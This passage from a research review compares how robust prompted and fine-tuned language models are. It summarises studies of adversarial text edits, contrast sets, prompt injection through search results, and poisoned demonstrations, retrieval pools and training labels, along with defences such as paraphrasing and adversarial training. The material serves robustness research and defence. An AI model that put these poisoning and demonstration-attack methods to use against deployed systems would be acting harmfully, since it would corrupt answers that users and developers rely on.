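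ChatGPT came first on all five tasks, though on SST-2 it beat Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned Google model, by only one item. Most of the other prompted models scored close to chance. GPT-J and BLOOM, two open models, had identical error rates on every task, which suggests that both kept giving the same answer.

The study provides little evidence on how prompting compares with fine-tuning. Its DeBERTa classified only 33.1% of the altered film reviews correctly, but that version had been fine-tuned for NLI, not sentiment. The DeBERTa that Wang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned for sentiment on SST-2 scored 57.9% on AdvGLUE's larger test set, close to ChatGPT's result. Wang, Hu and colleagues also give no scores on the unaltered items, so readers can't tell how much the alterations lowered ChatGPT's accuracy.

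### Attacks fitted to the model under test

A fresh attack searches for changes that fool the particular model under test. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, ran five such attacks on 19 fine-tuned models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. They used 100 examples each from MNLI and AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. The usual measure of an attack is

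> success rate = (items the model got right before the attack but wrong after it) / (items it got right before)

This measure counts every changed answer as an error, even when the attack changed the meaning of the text. Gupta and colleagues therefore required the right answer to stay the same. They also required the altered text to get past a BERT model trained to detect text altered by TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms.

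Attack success rates fell sharply under the stricter definition. TextFooler's rate against GPT-2 XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%, though the detector caught this attack most easily. Even DeepWordBug, which alters characters and was the least affected of the five attacks on MNLI, lost much of its apparent success.

The detector accounted for part of the fall, but the attacks also often changed the meaning of the text. For three of the five attacks, about 40% of the altered MNLI items had a different correct answer, and the share was higher still for a fourth. On AG News, the share ranged from 11% to 32%. These figures are uncertain because GPT-4 determined the correct answers, and Gupta and colleagues estimate that it was wrong 10% to 20% of the time. The usual success rate could still seriously distort a comparison of prompting with fine-tuning, because if an attack turns an entailment into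 a contradiction, it counts a model that correctly answers "contradiction" as fooled.

None of these teams attacked the same model both prompted and fine-tuned, with attacks fitted to each version. Gupta and colleagues attacked only fine-tuned models, and the other two teams tested prompted models with attacks fitted to fine-tuned ones. A size-matched comparison is still missing. In it, the attacker would get the same number of attempts against the prompted and fine-tuned versions, people would check the labels of the altered items, and the researchers would try every successful attack on the other version too.

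If the prompted version resisted its own attacks better, the result would support the first position, because model size and the choice of test items could not explain the difference. Equal success rates would support the second position. If the rates were equal but few attacks worked on both versions, they would also suggest that much of GPT-3's lead on AdvGLUE came from how its items were selected. If attacks usually fooled both versions, that would suggest that both inherited their weaknesses from pretraining. The researchers would have to repeat the test with several sets of demonstrations and several fine-tuning runs, because an attack might exploit a quirk of one prompt or run.

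### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues had experts write the edits without looking at any model's answers, so that the items would not be selected against a particular model. They made contrast sets for ten datasets and estimate that one person can write about 1,000 edited items in a week. Each edit is small, so it tends to preserve any surface clue in the original while changing the answer. In SNLI, for example, the word "cat" often appears in contradictions but almost never in entailments. An edit that turns a contradiction about a cat into an entailment keeps the word, so a model that relies on it will get the new item wrong.

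A model passes a contrast set only if it gets every item in the set right. Consistency is the share of sets it passes:

> consistency = (sets with every item answered correctly) / (all sets)

Suppose each set has two items with opposite answers, and consistency is the share of sets in which a model gets both right. A model that gives both items the same answer always gets exactly one right, so its accuracy is 50% but its consistency is zero. Consistency can't exceed accuracy on the original items or on the edited ones, and it is usually lower than both even for a good model. If a model gets 90% of the items right and its errors are unrelated, it gets both items right in only 81% of the pairs.

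Si and colleagues tested GPT-3 on three of the ten datasets: IMDb (film reviews), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Quoref (questions that depend on working out whom or what a phrase refers to). They reported F1 for Quoref and percentage accuracy for the other two, but did not report consistency.

| Dataset | Model | Original items | Edited items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | BERT, fine-tuned | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 |
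| | GPT-3, prompted | 94.1 | 93.6 | 0.5 |
| Quoref | XLNet, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 |
| | GPT-3, prompted | 86.1 | 77.0 | 9.1 |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 |
| | GPT-3, prompted | 85.5 | 80.0 | 5.5 |

BoolQ is the clearest comparison because GPT-3 and RoBERTa did almost equally well on the original questions. These results are stronger evidence of robustness than those on AdvGLUE, since nobody chose the edits for their effect on RoBERTa. But they don't show which model is more consistent. If every original question had one edited version, RoBERTa's consistency could be from 57.2% to 71.1% and GPT-3's from 65.5% to 80.0%, depending on how often each model got both questions in a pair wrong.

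The table also compares GPT-3, a very large prompted model, with small fine-tuned ones. Gupta and colleagues' best fine-tuned model scored 95.7% on the edited IMDb reviews, two points above GPT-3. On the BoolQ contrast set, their best model scored 79.3%, almost the same as GPT-3. The fine-tuned model had a larger gap between ordinary and contrast-set questions, at 9.9 points, because it did better on the ordinary ones. Picking the best model for each test slightly favours fine-tuning, but much of GPT-3's advantage still seems to have come from comparing it with weak fine-tuned models.

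Larger fine-tuned models still failed simple tests. All 19 models scored above 89% on QQP, but one scored only 51% on 53 basic checks, which include edits that preserve the correct answer and edits that change it. Larger versions of a model generally did better, though not on every check. The fine-tuned Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, did no better than the older T5, with 11 billion.

### Whether written reasoning helps

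Gupta and colleagues also prompted the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 with eight demonstrations and measured its consistency on contrast sets. Consistency was considerably higher than in the 2020 results for four datasets, including IMDb and Quoref, but not for BoolQ or DROP. It remained low on every dataset except IMDb. Flan-T5's instruction tuning had included training data for all but one of the tasks, so the results don't reflect prompting alone.

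Having Flan-T5 write out its reasoning did not raise consistency on any dataset. Sampling several lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer raised it on only two, both of which involve time. Flan-T5 dates from 2022, and its reasoning consisted of short explanations modelled on those in the prompt. Current reasoning models learn to check their work at length, so they might catch an edit that Flan-T5 missed. They might also pay more attention to irrelevant text, since longer reasoning led several models to rely more on misleading features in the 2025 study of inverse scaling.

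### Changes in what users ask

Real inputs also change without anyone deliberately altering them. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied such changes in WildChat, a collection of a million user queries to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts from one period, group of users or region and tested them on prompts from another. This gave 81 fine-tuned models and 192 combinations of training and test data.

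For each combination, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with those of a second model, which Seegmiller and Preum had fine-tuned on prompts from the same source as the test. The first model lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the prompts came from a different group of users. These percentages don't measure drops in accuracy, because GPT-4o could prefer one of two acceptable answers. In one example, a model trained on early prompts lost 53% of its comparisons and tied 15% on prompts from four months later.

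The prompts differed most between regions. MAUVE measures how much two collections of text overlap, with values near 0 meaning a large difference. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, and prompts from different regions averaged 0.05. Differences in the prompts may not explain all of the losses, however. The training answers came from several OpenAI models, so the second model may also have learned a style of answer that suited the test better.

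The experiment shows that recent, local training data help a fine-tuned model, but it did not test models with examples in their prompts. Giving the original models a few recent prompts and answers as demonstrations would show whether ICL can adapt to such changes without further training.

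## Manipulated demonstrations and instructions

A developer can adapt a prompted model to new data by changing its demonstrations, but anyone else who can edit them can also change the model's answers without modifying the model or the test item. Similarly, an attacker who edits fine-tuning examples can change what the model learns during training.

### What an attacker can reach

The developer may write a fixed set of demonstrations, the user may supply some with a request, or a retrieval system may select stored examples that resemble each test item. A fixed set is the hardest for outsiders to tamper with. Users who supply their own demonstrations mostly put their own answers at risk, unless someone else relies on those answers, as when a model screens applications. Retrieval is more exposed because the stored collection may include reviews, web pages and other text that strangers can write.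 Xian, Wang and colleagues examined 225 retrieval set-ups in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2025) and found them vulnerable to poisoned entries.

An attacker might change a demonstration's text, its label or both, or might target the instructions. *PromptRobust* (2023) altered task instructions with typos, synonyms and changes of style, and concluded that the language models of the time were not robust enough to these changes. *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (2023) placed a second question inside web search results and checked whether models still answered the user's question. This kind of attack needs no demonstrations, so it also threatens a fine-tuned model that reads retrieved text.

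Attackers also differ in what they know. In the main experiment of *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2023), the attacker knows the test item and its correct answer and sees the probability the model gives each label. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu et al., 2024) assumes a much less informed attacker, who controls part of the pool of examples but does not know the test items, the model or the prompt format.

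### Measuring the damage

The usual measure is again the attack success rate, here the share of its clean accuracy that a model loses. A fall from 90% to 45% and a fall from 60% to 30% both give a rate of 50%, so readers also need the accuracies before and after the attack. Counting changed answers can be even more misleading. In *From Theory to Practice* (2025), small edits to the demonstrations changed 67% of a model's answers on a sentiment task with three labels, but its accuracy rose from 33% to 37%. The model was close to guessing both times, so it had little accuracy above chance to lose.

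An attacker who wants to cause one particular error with no other visible effect can plant a cue in the demonstrations, like the extra sentence in the film reviews described earlier. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies models that classify rows of a table from labelled rows in their input. It measures such an attack by how often a model classifies malicious rows with the cue as harmless. It separately measures accuracy on rows without the cue, to check for damage that a developer might notice.

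### Poisoned prompts and poisoned training sets

| | Poisoned demonstrations | Poisoned fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The prompt, or the collection that supplies it, while the model is in use | The training data, before training |
| Persistence | Until someone removes the examples | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| Cost to the attacker | A few edits may be enough, but they have to reach the prompt each time | Often more edits, but one success affects every later use |
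| Detectability | Anyone can read a fixed prompt, but retrieved examples change with every query | Ordinary accuracy tests may miss the damage |

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports an extreme case of hidden damage in a vehicle-sound classifier. Changing 48 truck labels to "car" in the training set, 0.5% of all labels, made the classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, yet its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by about 3 points at most. The attack was also larger than the 0.5% figure implies, because the 48 labels were about a sixth of all truck labels.

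Flipping labels across all classes is easier to notice, and its effect depends on the learning method. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found that flipping 5% of the labels in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.4 points. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost no more than 0.75 points even with 20% of the labels flipped.

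*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) warns that traditional defences may struggle with poisoned prompts because these prompts do not change the model's weights. However, this also makes recovery easy.

Both ICL and fine-tuning are therefore vulnerable to untrusted examples. An ICL prompt holds few examples, so each one can strongly affect the prediction. An attacker may also be able to choose the edits to a prompt after seeing the test item, whereas no attacker can tailor a fine-tuning set to every future query. Wang et al. and He et al. attacked only prompted models, so their results can't show which method loses more accuracy when the same examples are poisoned.

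### Edits fitted to one test item

Wang and colleagues changed words and characters in the demonstrations, but not the labels or the test item. They used a sentence-similarity model to keep each edited demonstration close in meaning to the original. The table gives LLaMA-7B's percentage accuracy before and after the attack, with one, four and eight demonstrations. The task is to sort encyclopedia entries by type in DBpedia and questions by type in TREC.

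| Task | One: clean | One: attacked | Four: clean | Four: attacked | Eight: clean | Eight: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 71.0 | 28.8 | 78.4 | 6.8 | 77.8 | 1.8 |
| SST-2 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 81.8 | 45.8 | 92.2 | 40.2 |
| TREC | 53.4 | 31.0 | 51.0 | 11.0 | 58.4 | 5.4 |
| RTE | 73.4 | 16.4 | 59.0 | 0.2 | 61.8 | 0.0 |

Accuracy on RTE, which has two labels, could reach zero because the attacker searched for new edits for every test item and stopped when the answer became wrong. Zero accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the model learned the task backwards. With eight clean demonstrations, the model was only about 12 points better than chance, so many of its correct answers probably had only a narrow margin over the wrong label, and a small disturbance could change them.

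Wang and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations make in-context learning less robust. However, their attacker could edit every demonstration, so a longer prompt also gave the attacker more text to change. On SST-2, accuracy under attack was about the same with one demonstration as with eight, but the attack success rate rose from 42% to 56% because clean accuracy had increased. On the other three tasks, accuracy under attack fell sharply as demonstrations were added.

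The attack was weaker when the attacker did not know the test item. Wang and colleagues reused demonstrations edited for one item on other items. With eight demonstrations, average accuracy fell from 78.6% to 52.7% on DBpedia but rose slightly on RTE. Edits fitted to 15 items at once transferred better, reducing accuracy on unseen items to 21.7% on DBpedia and from 93.7% to 55.3% on SST-2, but only from 63.9% to 57.7% on RTE. These figures better reflect the danger of a poisoned prompt that serves many users.

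### A poisoned pool of examples

He et al. edited a pool of examples from which the user randomly draws demonstrations. Their method makes up to five changes to an example while keeping its label correct. The changes are chosen to disturb a language model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes from the prompt. The next table shows results averaged over five classification tasks, with five demonstrations per prompt and every example in the pool poisoned. It also includes a comparison pool with random labels and unedited text.

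| Model | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Changed characters | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 66.2 | 51.8 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 14.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.3 | 57.9 | 15.5 | 21.9 | 15.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.0 | 74.5 | 63.2 | 64.6 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4 | 85.7 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 76.8 | 74.4 |

He et al. write that random labels lowered scores by less than 7 points, but that holds for only some of the tasks. With random labels, Llama 2 lost 29.5 points on a set of tweets classified by emotion. Even so, the edited texts lowered scores far more than the random labels did.

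The open models' scores are strangely low. Llama 2 scored 18.5% on SST-2 with synonym edits, although giving the same label every time would score about 50%. An attacker who doesn't know the test items should be able to push accuracy down to about chance, but not far below it. He et al. let the models generate answers freely, so the edits may often have made the models write something other than a label. A developer would notice such answers more easily than plausible wrong labels.

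GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost much less accuracy, but size may not be the reason. He and colleagues fitted the edits to each open model in the table, but they had no access to the internals of the two OpenAI models, so they used edits fitted to Llama 2. Those edits were also less effective against other open models, though they still lowered accuracy on SST-2 by more than 30 points. Smaller models such as Pythia-2.8B were affected more than larger ones.

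An attacker will seldom control the whole pool of demonstrations. Llama 2's accuracy on SST-2 fell by more than 7 points with 10% of the pool poisoned, and by 15 points with 20% poisoned. At 10%, a prompt with five randomly drawn demonstrations has a 41% chance of including at least one poisoned demonstration (1 − 0.9⁵). If only those prompts were affected, accuracy on them fell by about 17 points on average. The attack also remained effective with three and seven demonstrations and with two other prompt formats.

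### Retrieved demonstrations

Retrieval usually makes demonstrations more relevant, which can weaken one kind of attack but strengthen another. *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2024) compared random with retrieved demonstrations on six classification tasks, mostly with Llama 2 7B and eight demonstrations. The best retriever raised clean accuracy by 3.27 points. Retrieval lowered the success rate of attacks on the test item by 4.87% but raised that of attacks on the demonstrations by 2%. Yu and colleagues attribute the increase to overconfidence in the demonstrations. A model may well rely more on a label when the labelled text resembles the test item.

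Both averages are small, and the results conflict across tasks. The next table compares attack success rates, in per cent, for random demonstrations and those retrieved by SBERT, which matches sentences by meaning.

| Attack | SST-2, random | SST-2, retrieved | RTE, random | RTE, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited text (Wang and colleagues' method) | 33.6 | 27.2 | 14.3 | 27.5 |
| Swapped labels | 92.3 | 99.6 | 91.6 | 95.5 |
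| Half of the pool replaced with unrelated examples | 1.7 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 15.5 |

Retrieval made the text edits less effective on SST-2 but almost twice as effective on RTE. Swapping labels sharply reduced accuracy with or without retrieval. With random demonstrations, it lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 92.7% to about 7%, a stronger reversal than in the flipped-label experiments on GPT-3 and PaLM. Yu and colleagues report that many of the attacks fitted to Llama 2 7B carried over to its larger 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions and to Mistral-7B.

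Retrieved documents can mislead a model even when they contain no labelled examples. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), models answered health questions more accurately with helpful documents than with none, but documents written to mislead often reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Accuracy fell less on questions about COVID-19, perhaps because the models' pretraining data included so much about it.

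### How one example moves a prediction

Theorists study this weakness in linear regression, where they can calculate the effect of each example exactly. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 3 → 6, and the task is to predict the output for 4. Fitting a line y = wx by least squares gives

> w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ² = 28 / 14 = 2

so the prediction is 8. Now an attacker who wants the answer 20 changes the last output from 6 to 20. The sum in the numerator becomes 2 + 8 + 60 = 70, w becomes 5, and the prediction is 20.

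The attack works because the prediction is a weighted sum of the example outputs. For a new input x, the output of example i has the weight x·xᵢ / Σ xⱼ², which is 12/14 for the last pair, so raising that output by 14 raises the prediction by 12. Since the output has no limit, the attacker can produce any prediction.

More clean examples dilute the change. If the prompt contained each pair ten times, changing one output from 6 to 20 would raise the prediction from 8 to only 9.2. But an attacker who could make the same change to all ten copies, a third of the 30 outputs, would get a prediction of 20 again, because the effect here depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than the length of the prompt.

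Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, proved a similar result for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Their network has one layer and linear attention, and they trained it to do linear regression from examples in its input. Such a network learns to take one step of gradient descent on the examples, and its prediction is again a weighted sum of their outputs. An attacker can therefore force any chosen prediction by replacing any one example. The attacker can even leave the false example's input or output ordinary, provided they can freely choose the other.

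They then attacked networks built like GPT-2, with 40 examples of 20 numbers each. Changing the input of one example was enough to bring the prediction close to the attacker's target, but an attacker who changed outputs usually had to change several. As in the small case above, longer prompts helped when the attacker could change a fixed number of examples, but not when the attacker could change a fixed share of them. This suggests that Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded more often with eight demonstrations at least partly because it could edit all eight.

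The proof does not carry over directly to classification. A label such as "Yes" can't take an extreme value, so one false label has limited influence. Even in regression, the GPT-2-style networks did not behave like the simple formula. Attacks calculated for the one-layer network increased their errors but did not make them produce the answer the attacker chose. Attacks fitted to least squares also transferred poorly.

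### Does a larger model resist better?

Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding layers. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding layers did help against a milder attack, in which everything in the prompt is true. Li and colleagues asked GPT-2 models for Rafael Nadal's best sport after repeated statements that he is not good at basketball. The 12-layer model answered "basketball" after two repetitions, the 24-layer model after eight and the 36-layer model after 11. These models also differ in width, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, though the paper's theory does. In the linear transformers it analyzes, each layer performs one step of gradient descent, and a deeper model can take smaller steps, which a run of misleading examples disturbs less.

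The two results are compatible, because Li and colleagues' attacker can use only correct examples near the boundary between the labels, while Anwar and colleagues' attacker can insert any values. Extra depth might protect against the first attacker but not the second.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, make a more general claim, that robustness grows with a model's capacity. They derive this bound on the expected error in the worst case:

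> worst-case error ≤ normal error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + O(1/N)

Here d is the number of input features, N is the number of demonstrations, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The capacity m is the size of each attention head, a part of the transformer that relates tokens to one another. The adversary's strength ρ is the limit on how far the task distribution may shift from the expected one. If the first added term stays constant, ρ can grow in proportion to √m, so a model with four times the capacity would tolerate twice the shift.

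The bound assumes a one-layer linear transformer pretrained to its optimum on regression tasks with Gaussian data. It also assumes a different adversary from the ones above. This adversary can make the task unusual, but the demonstrations always fit the task, so the bound doesn't cover false or edited examples.

Its central term is also hard to justify. According to Zhang and colleagues, the optimal model performs ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Neither the formula for that prediction nor their bound on its sensitivity to the task contains m. The factor √(d/m) comes from a scaling assumption added in the proof, so the link between capacity and robustness is closer to an assumption than a result.

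Zhang and colleagues also flipped labels in the prompts of 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight demonstrations, this share rose from 0.44 for the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 0.51 for the 1.5-billion version and 0.59 for the 3-billion version. With four demonstrations, it was slightly lower for the 7-billion version (0.57) than for the 3-billion version (0.60). They describe flipping at most half of the labels, and their account of the set-up doesn't explain the values above 0.5.

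They found that models with poor clean accuracy tolerated almost no flipped labels, and took this as evidence that robustness requires in-context learning ability. But a model with clean accuracy below 70% fails their test even with no labels flipped, so the definition alone produces much of this pattern. A model that stays accurate with half its labels wrong may also be relying on its pretraining prior. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this for sentiment analysis and call it "pseudo-robustness". In the earlier flipped-label experiments, larger models followed false labels more often, so greater capacity can also make a model easier to mislead.

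### Defences and what they cost

A developer who uses a fixed set of demonstrations can check it once and protect it from changes, but larger pools need automatic checks. One option is to score how unlikely each text is under a language model and reject texts with unusually high scores. However, He and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms raised the score only slightly, from an average of 5.5 for clean SST-2 examples to 6.7 for altered ones.

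Having GPT-4 paraphrase the examples worked better. The figures are Llama 2's average accuracies over the same five tasks.

| Pool | Without paraphrasing | With paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.3 | 71.6 |
| Synonyms | 15.5 | 40.4 |
| Changed characters | 21.9 | 50.0 |
| Added tokens | 15.2 | 65.0 |

Paraphrasing removed most of the damage from added tokens, which have no meaning to preserve, but less than half of the damage from synonyms, and it can't correct a false label. On clean data, it lowered scores by less than a point on average, with results ranging from a loss of 5.5 points on SST-2 to a gain of 2.4 on the tweets.

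Yu and colleagues propose DARD, which adds attacked versions of examples to the pool from which the retriever draws demonstrations. It needs no training, and it lowered attack success rates by 15% compared with their baselines while maintaining accuracy on ordinary data. For systems that retrieve documents, *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) lists defences at each stage, including training the retriever to tell relevant documents from plausible but misleading ones.

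Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training. Anwar and colleagues trained their GPT-2-style networks on prompts with up to three changed examples, and the networks resisted attacks that changed as many as seven. Adding this training at the end worked about as well as using it from the start. It reduced accuracy on clean prompts slightly when the attacks changed inputs and moderately when they changed outputs.

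Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, shows why some loss can be unavoidable. The study concerns attacks on the test item, with clean demonstrations. A linear transformer with enough layers, adversarially pretrained across many tasks, can approach the best possible accuracy under attack on a new task. Ordinary pretraining can't achieve this even with unlimited data. If the two classes have means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, the best weights for a linear classifier are

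> without an attack: Σ⁻¹μ
> under attack: (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

where I is the identity matrix and τ is a number that grows with the size of the attack.

In an invented example, the first feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Both separate the classes equally well, but a tiny change can reverse the second. The ordinary classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10, which makes it very sensitive to the second feature. With τ = 0.5, which corresponds to changes of up to about 0.35, the robust classifier's weights are 0.67 and 0.20. The ordinary classifier is right 92% of the time on clean items and 15% under attack, while the robust one is right 85% and 75% of the time. The robust classifier loses 7 points on clean data because it largely ignores the second feature, which is reliable only without an attack. Kumano also proves that, under mild conditions, robust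 prediction needs more demonstrations than ordinary prediction to come equally close to its best possible accuracy.

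## Methods between prompting and fine-tuning

If prompting preserves a model's robustness and training adds accuracy, a method that combines them might offer both. Prompt tuning freezes the weights and trains a short prefix added to the input. Pattern-based fine-tuning changes the weights but keeps the model's original output layer. Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks so that it can do new ones from a prompt. In-context fine-tuning trains a model on inputs that contain demonstrations.

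### Prompt tuning

A language model begins by converting each token of its input into a vector. An ordinary prompt can supply only the vectors that belong to real tokens. Prompt tuning, as Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) proposed it in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, puts extra vectors in front of the input and learns their values from labelled examples. If X is the matrix of input vectors and P the matrix of learned ones, training looks for

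> P* = argmax over P of Σ log Pr_θ(y | [P; X])

where y is the right answer, θ stands for the model's weights, and the sum runs over the training examples. The error signal passes back through the whole network, but only P changes. In the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The usual prefix of 100 vectors therefore has about 410,000, less than one for every 20,000 weights in the model. Demonstrations have to fit into the input window, whereas a learned prefix can draw on a training set of any size.

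Lester and colleagues expected that freezing the weights would make the model less able to memorise the word cues and spurious correlations of one dataset. But a frozen model may already respond to word overlap, and a prefix could strengthen that response if doing so lowered the training error. A prefix may also contain information about the dataset it was trained on. When Lester and colleagues looked up the real words closest to the vectors learned on BoolQ, they often found "science", "technology" and "engineering", and about 20% of BoolQ's questions are about nature or science. They suggest that the prefix may prepare the model for a particular subject, which would help only while the subject stays the same.

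They tested robustness by training T5 on SQuAD with each method and evaluating it on six other question-answering datasets. Si and colleagues compared these results with their own for GPT-3. All figures are F1 scores.

| Test set | Source of the text | T5, fine-tuned | T5, prompt-tuned | GPT-3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 | 87.8 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 | 84.8 |
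| BioASQ | Medical articles | 77.9 | 79.1 | 86.2 |
| RACE | English exams | 59.8 | 60.7 | 69.0 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 | 67.7 |

T5 averaged 71.7 on the six shifted sets with prompt tuning and 69.7 with fine-tuning, and prompt tuning lost almost nothing on SQuAD. The whole gain comes from TextbookQA. On the other five sets, prompt tuning averages 72.7 and fine-tuning 72.8. Lester and colleagues argue that prompt tuning helps more when the domain changes more, noting that DROP, where it did worst relative to fine-tuning, uses Wikipedia text as SQuAD does. DuoRC doesn't fit this explanation, because its texts are about films and prompt tuning still scored lower than fine-tuning there.

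Prompted GPT-3 beat the prompt-tuned T5 on all six shifted sets and lost to it by 7 points on SQuAD. But GPT-3 is a different and larger model, so the table can't show how much learning the prefix reduced robustness. A prompted T5 would have been a better comparison. Lester and colleagues did try GPT-3's written prompts on T5 for a different set of tasks, and T5 did far worse than GPT-3 models of similar size.

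They also tested transfer between QQP and MRPC, a paraphrase-detection dataset of sentence pairs from news articles. After training on QQP, the prompt-tuned model scored 76.3% on MRPC and the fine-tuned model scored 73.1%. In the other direction, prompt tuning was 0.5 points ahead in accuracy but 1.2 points behind in F1. Unlike HANS and PAWS, none of these tests targets a known shortcut.

Prompt tuning also needs a large model to match full fine-tuning. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, it did so with the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 but fell behind with smaller versions. *Multitask Prompt Tuning Enables Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2023) gives in-distribution results for the 220-million-parameter version. Prompt tuning averaged 69.4 on four question-answering datasets, compared with 74.7 for fine-tuning. When trained and tested on PAWS, prompt tuning scored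 55.8 and fine-tuning 94.1. A prefix first trained on several other tasks reached 93.5, so the frozen model could do the task, but ordinary prompt tuning had not found a prefix that worked.

Awadalla and colleagues found that adapters and LoRA, which train few weights, were about as robust as full fine-tuning, so freezing most of the weights is not enough by itself to improve robustness.

### Pattern-based fine-tuning on altered inputs

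Awadalla and colleagues also found that pattern-based fine-tuning on a few SQuAD examples put models above the trend for full fine-tuning. Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues asked whether a similar advantage appears on AdvGLUE in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (2023). They used the largest ALBERT model, a relative of BERT with 235 million parameters.

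The comparison covers three pattern-based methods. LM-BFF uses one pattern and adds a similar solved example for each label to the input. PET trains a separate model on each of four patterns and combines their predictions. iPET also has the models label 500 unlabelled texts and then trains on those labels. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks. The relative drop is the gap divided by the GLUE score.

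| Method | Labelled examples | GLUE (%) | AdvGLUE (%) | Gap (points) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New output layer | Full training set | 91.7 | 59.3 | 32.4 | 35.3 |
| New output layer | 64 per label | 66.2 | 50.9 | 15.3 | 23.1 |
| LM-BFF | 64 per label | 81.4 | 51.3 | 30.1 | 36.9 |
| PET | 64 per label | 78.6 | 57.2 | 21.4 | 27.2 |
| iPET | Two samples of 64 per label | 80.8 | 58.1 | 22.7 | 28.1 |

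Nookala and colleagues conclude from the relative drops that LM-BFF is less robust than full fine-tuning, while PET and iPET are more robust. In percentage points, however, LM-BFF drops less than full fine-tuning. The model with a new output layer and 64 examples per label has the smallest drop on both measures, mainly because it learned the tasks badly.

Full fine-tuning scored higher than PET on AdvGLUE on average, but much of its lead came from RTE, where it scored 73.0% and PET only 54.0%, close to chance. PET scored higher on four of the other five test sets. Over those five, PET averaged 57.9%, iPET 58.1% and full fine-tuning 56.6%, which are good results for models with so few labelled examples.

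The test set may have contributed to them, though. Many AdvGLUE items were chosen to fool fully fine-tuned models, and ALBERT probably shares more of those models' weaknesses after full training than after training on 64 examples per label.

The experiment can't show which factor helped PET and iPET. Nookala and colleagues credit the multiple patterns and the unlabelled text, but LM-BFF trained for 1,000 steps while each PET model trained for 250, and iPET had twice as many labelled examples as the others. Results also varied between runs. LM-BFF's accuracy on altered MNLI items is 47.1% in one of their tables and 51.6% in another, apparently for the same set-up.

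They report that giving LM-BFF more examples reduced the relative drop on both tasks they tried. Their scores support this only for film reviews, where the drop fell from 39% with 16 examples per label to 33% with 256. On MNLI it rose from 29% to 36%, because accuracy improved by 14.1 points on ordinary items but only 4.5 on altered ones. A developer would still prefer the model given more examples, since it was more accurate on both kinds of item.

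The choice of pretrained model made a larger difference than any of these methods. With LM-BFF, a RoBERTa model scored 93.5% on ordinary film reviews and 58.8% on altered ones, while a BERT model of similar size scored 89.8% and 29.9%. Both received the same kind of fine-tuning, so the difference most likely comes from their pretraining, as the third position would predict.

### Instruction tuning

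Instruction tuning can change all of a model's weights, but it spreads the training over hundreds or thousands of tasks. It complicates the comparison between prompting and fine-tuning because an instruction-tuned model has already been fine-tuned when a developer prompts it. That training may even have included the task being tested, as Flan-T5's did for most of Gupta and colleagues' contrast sets.

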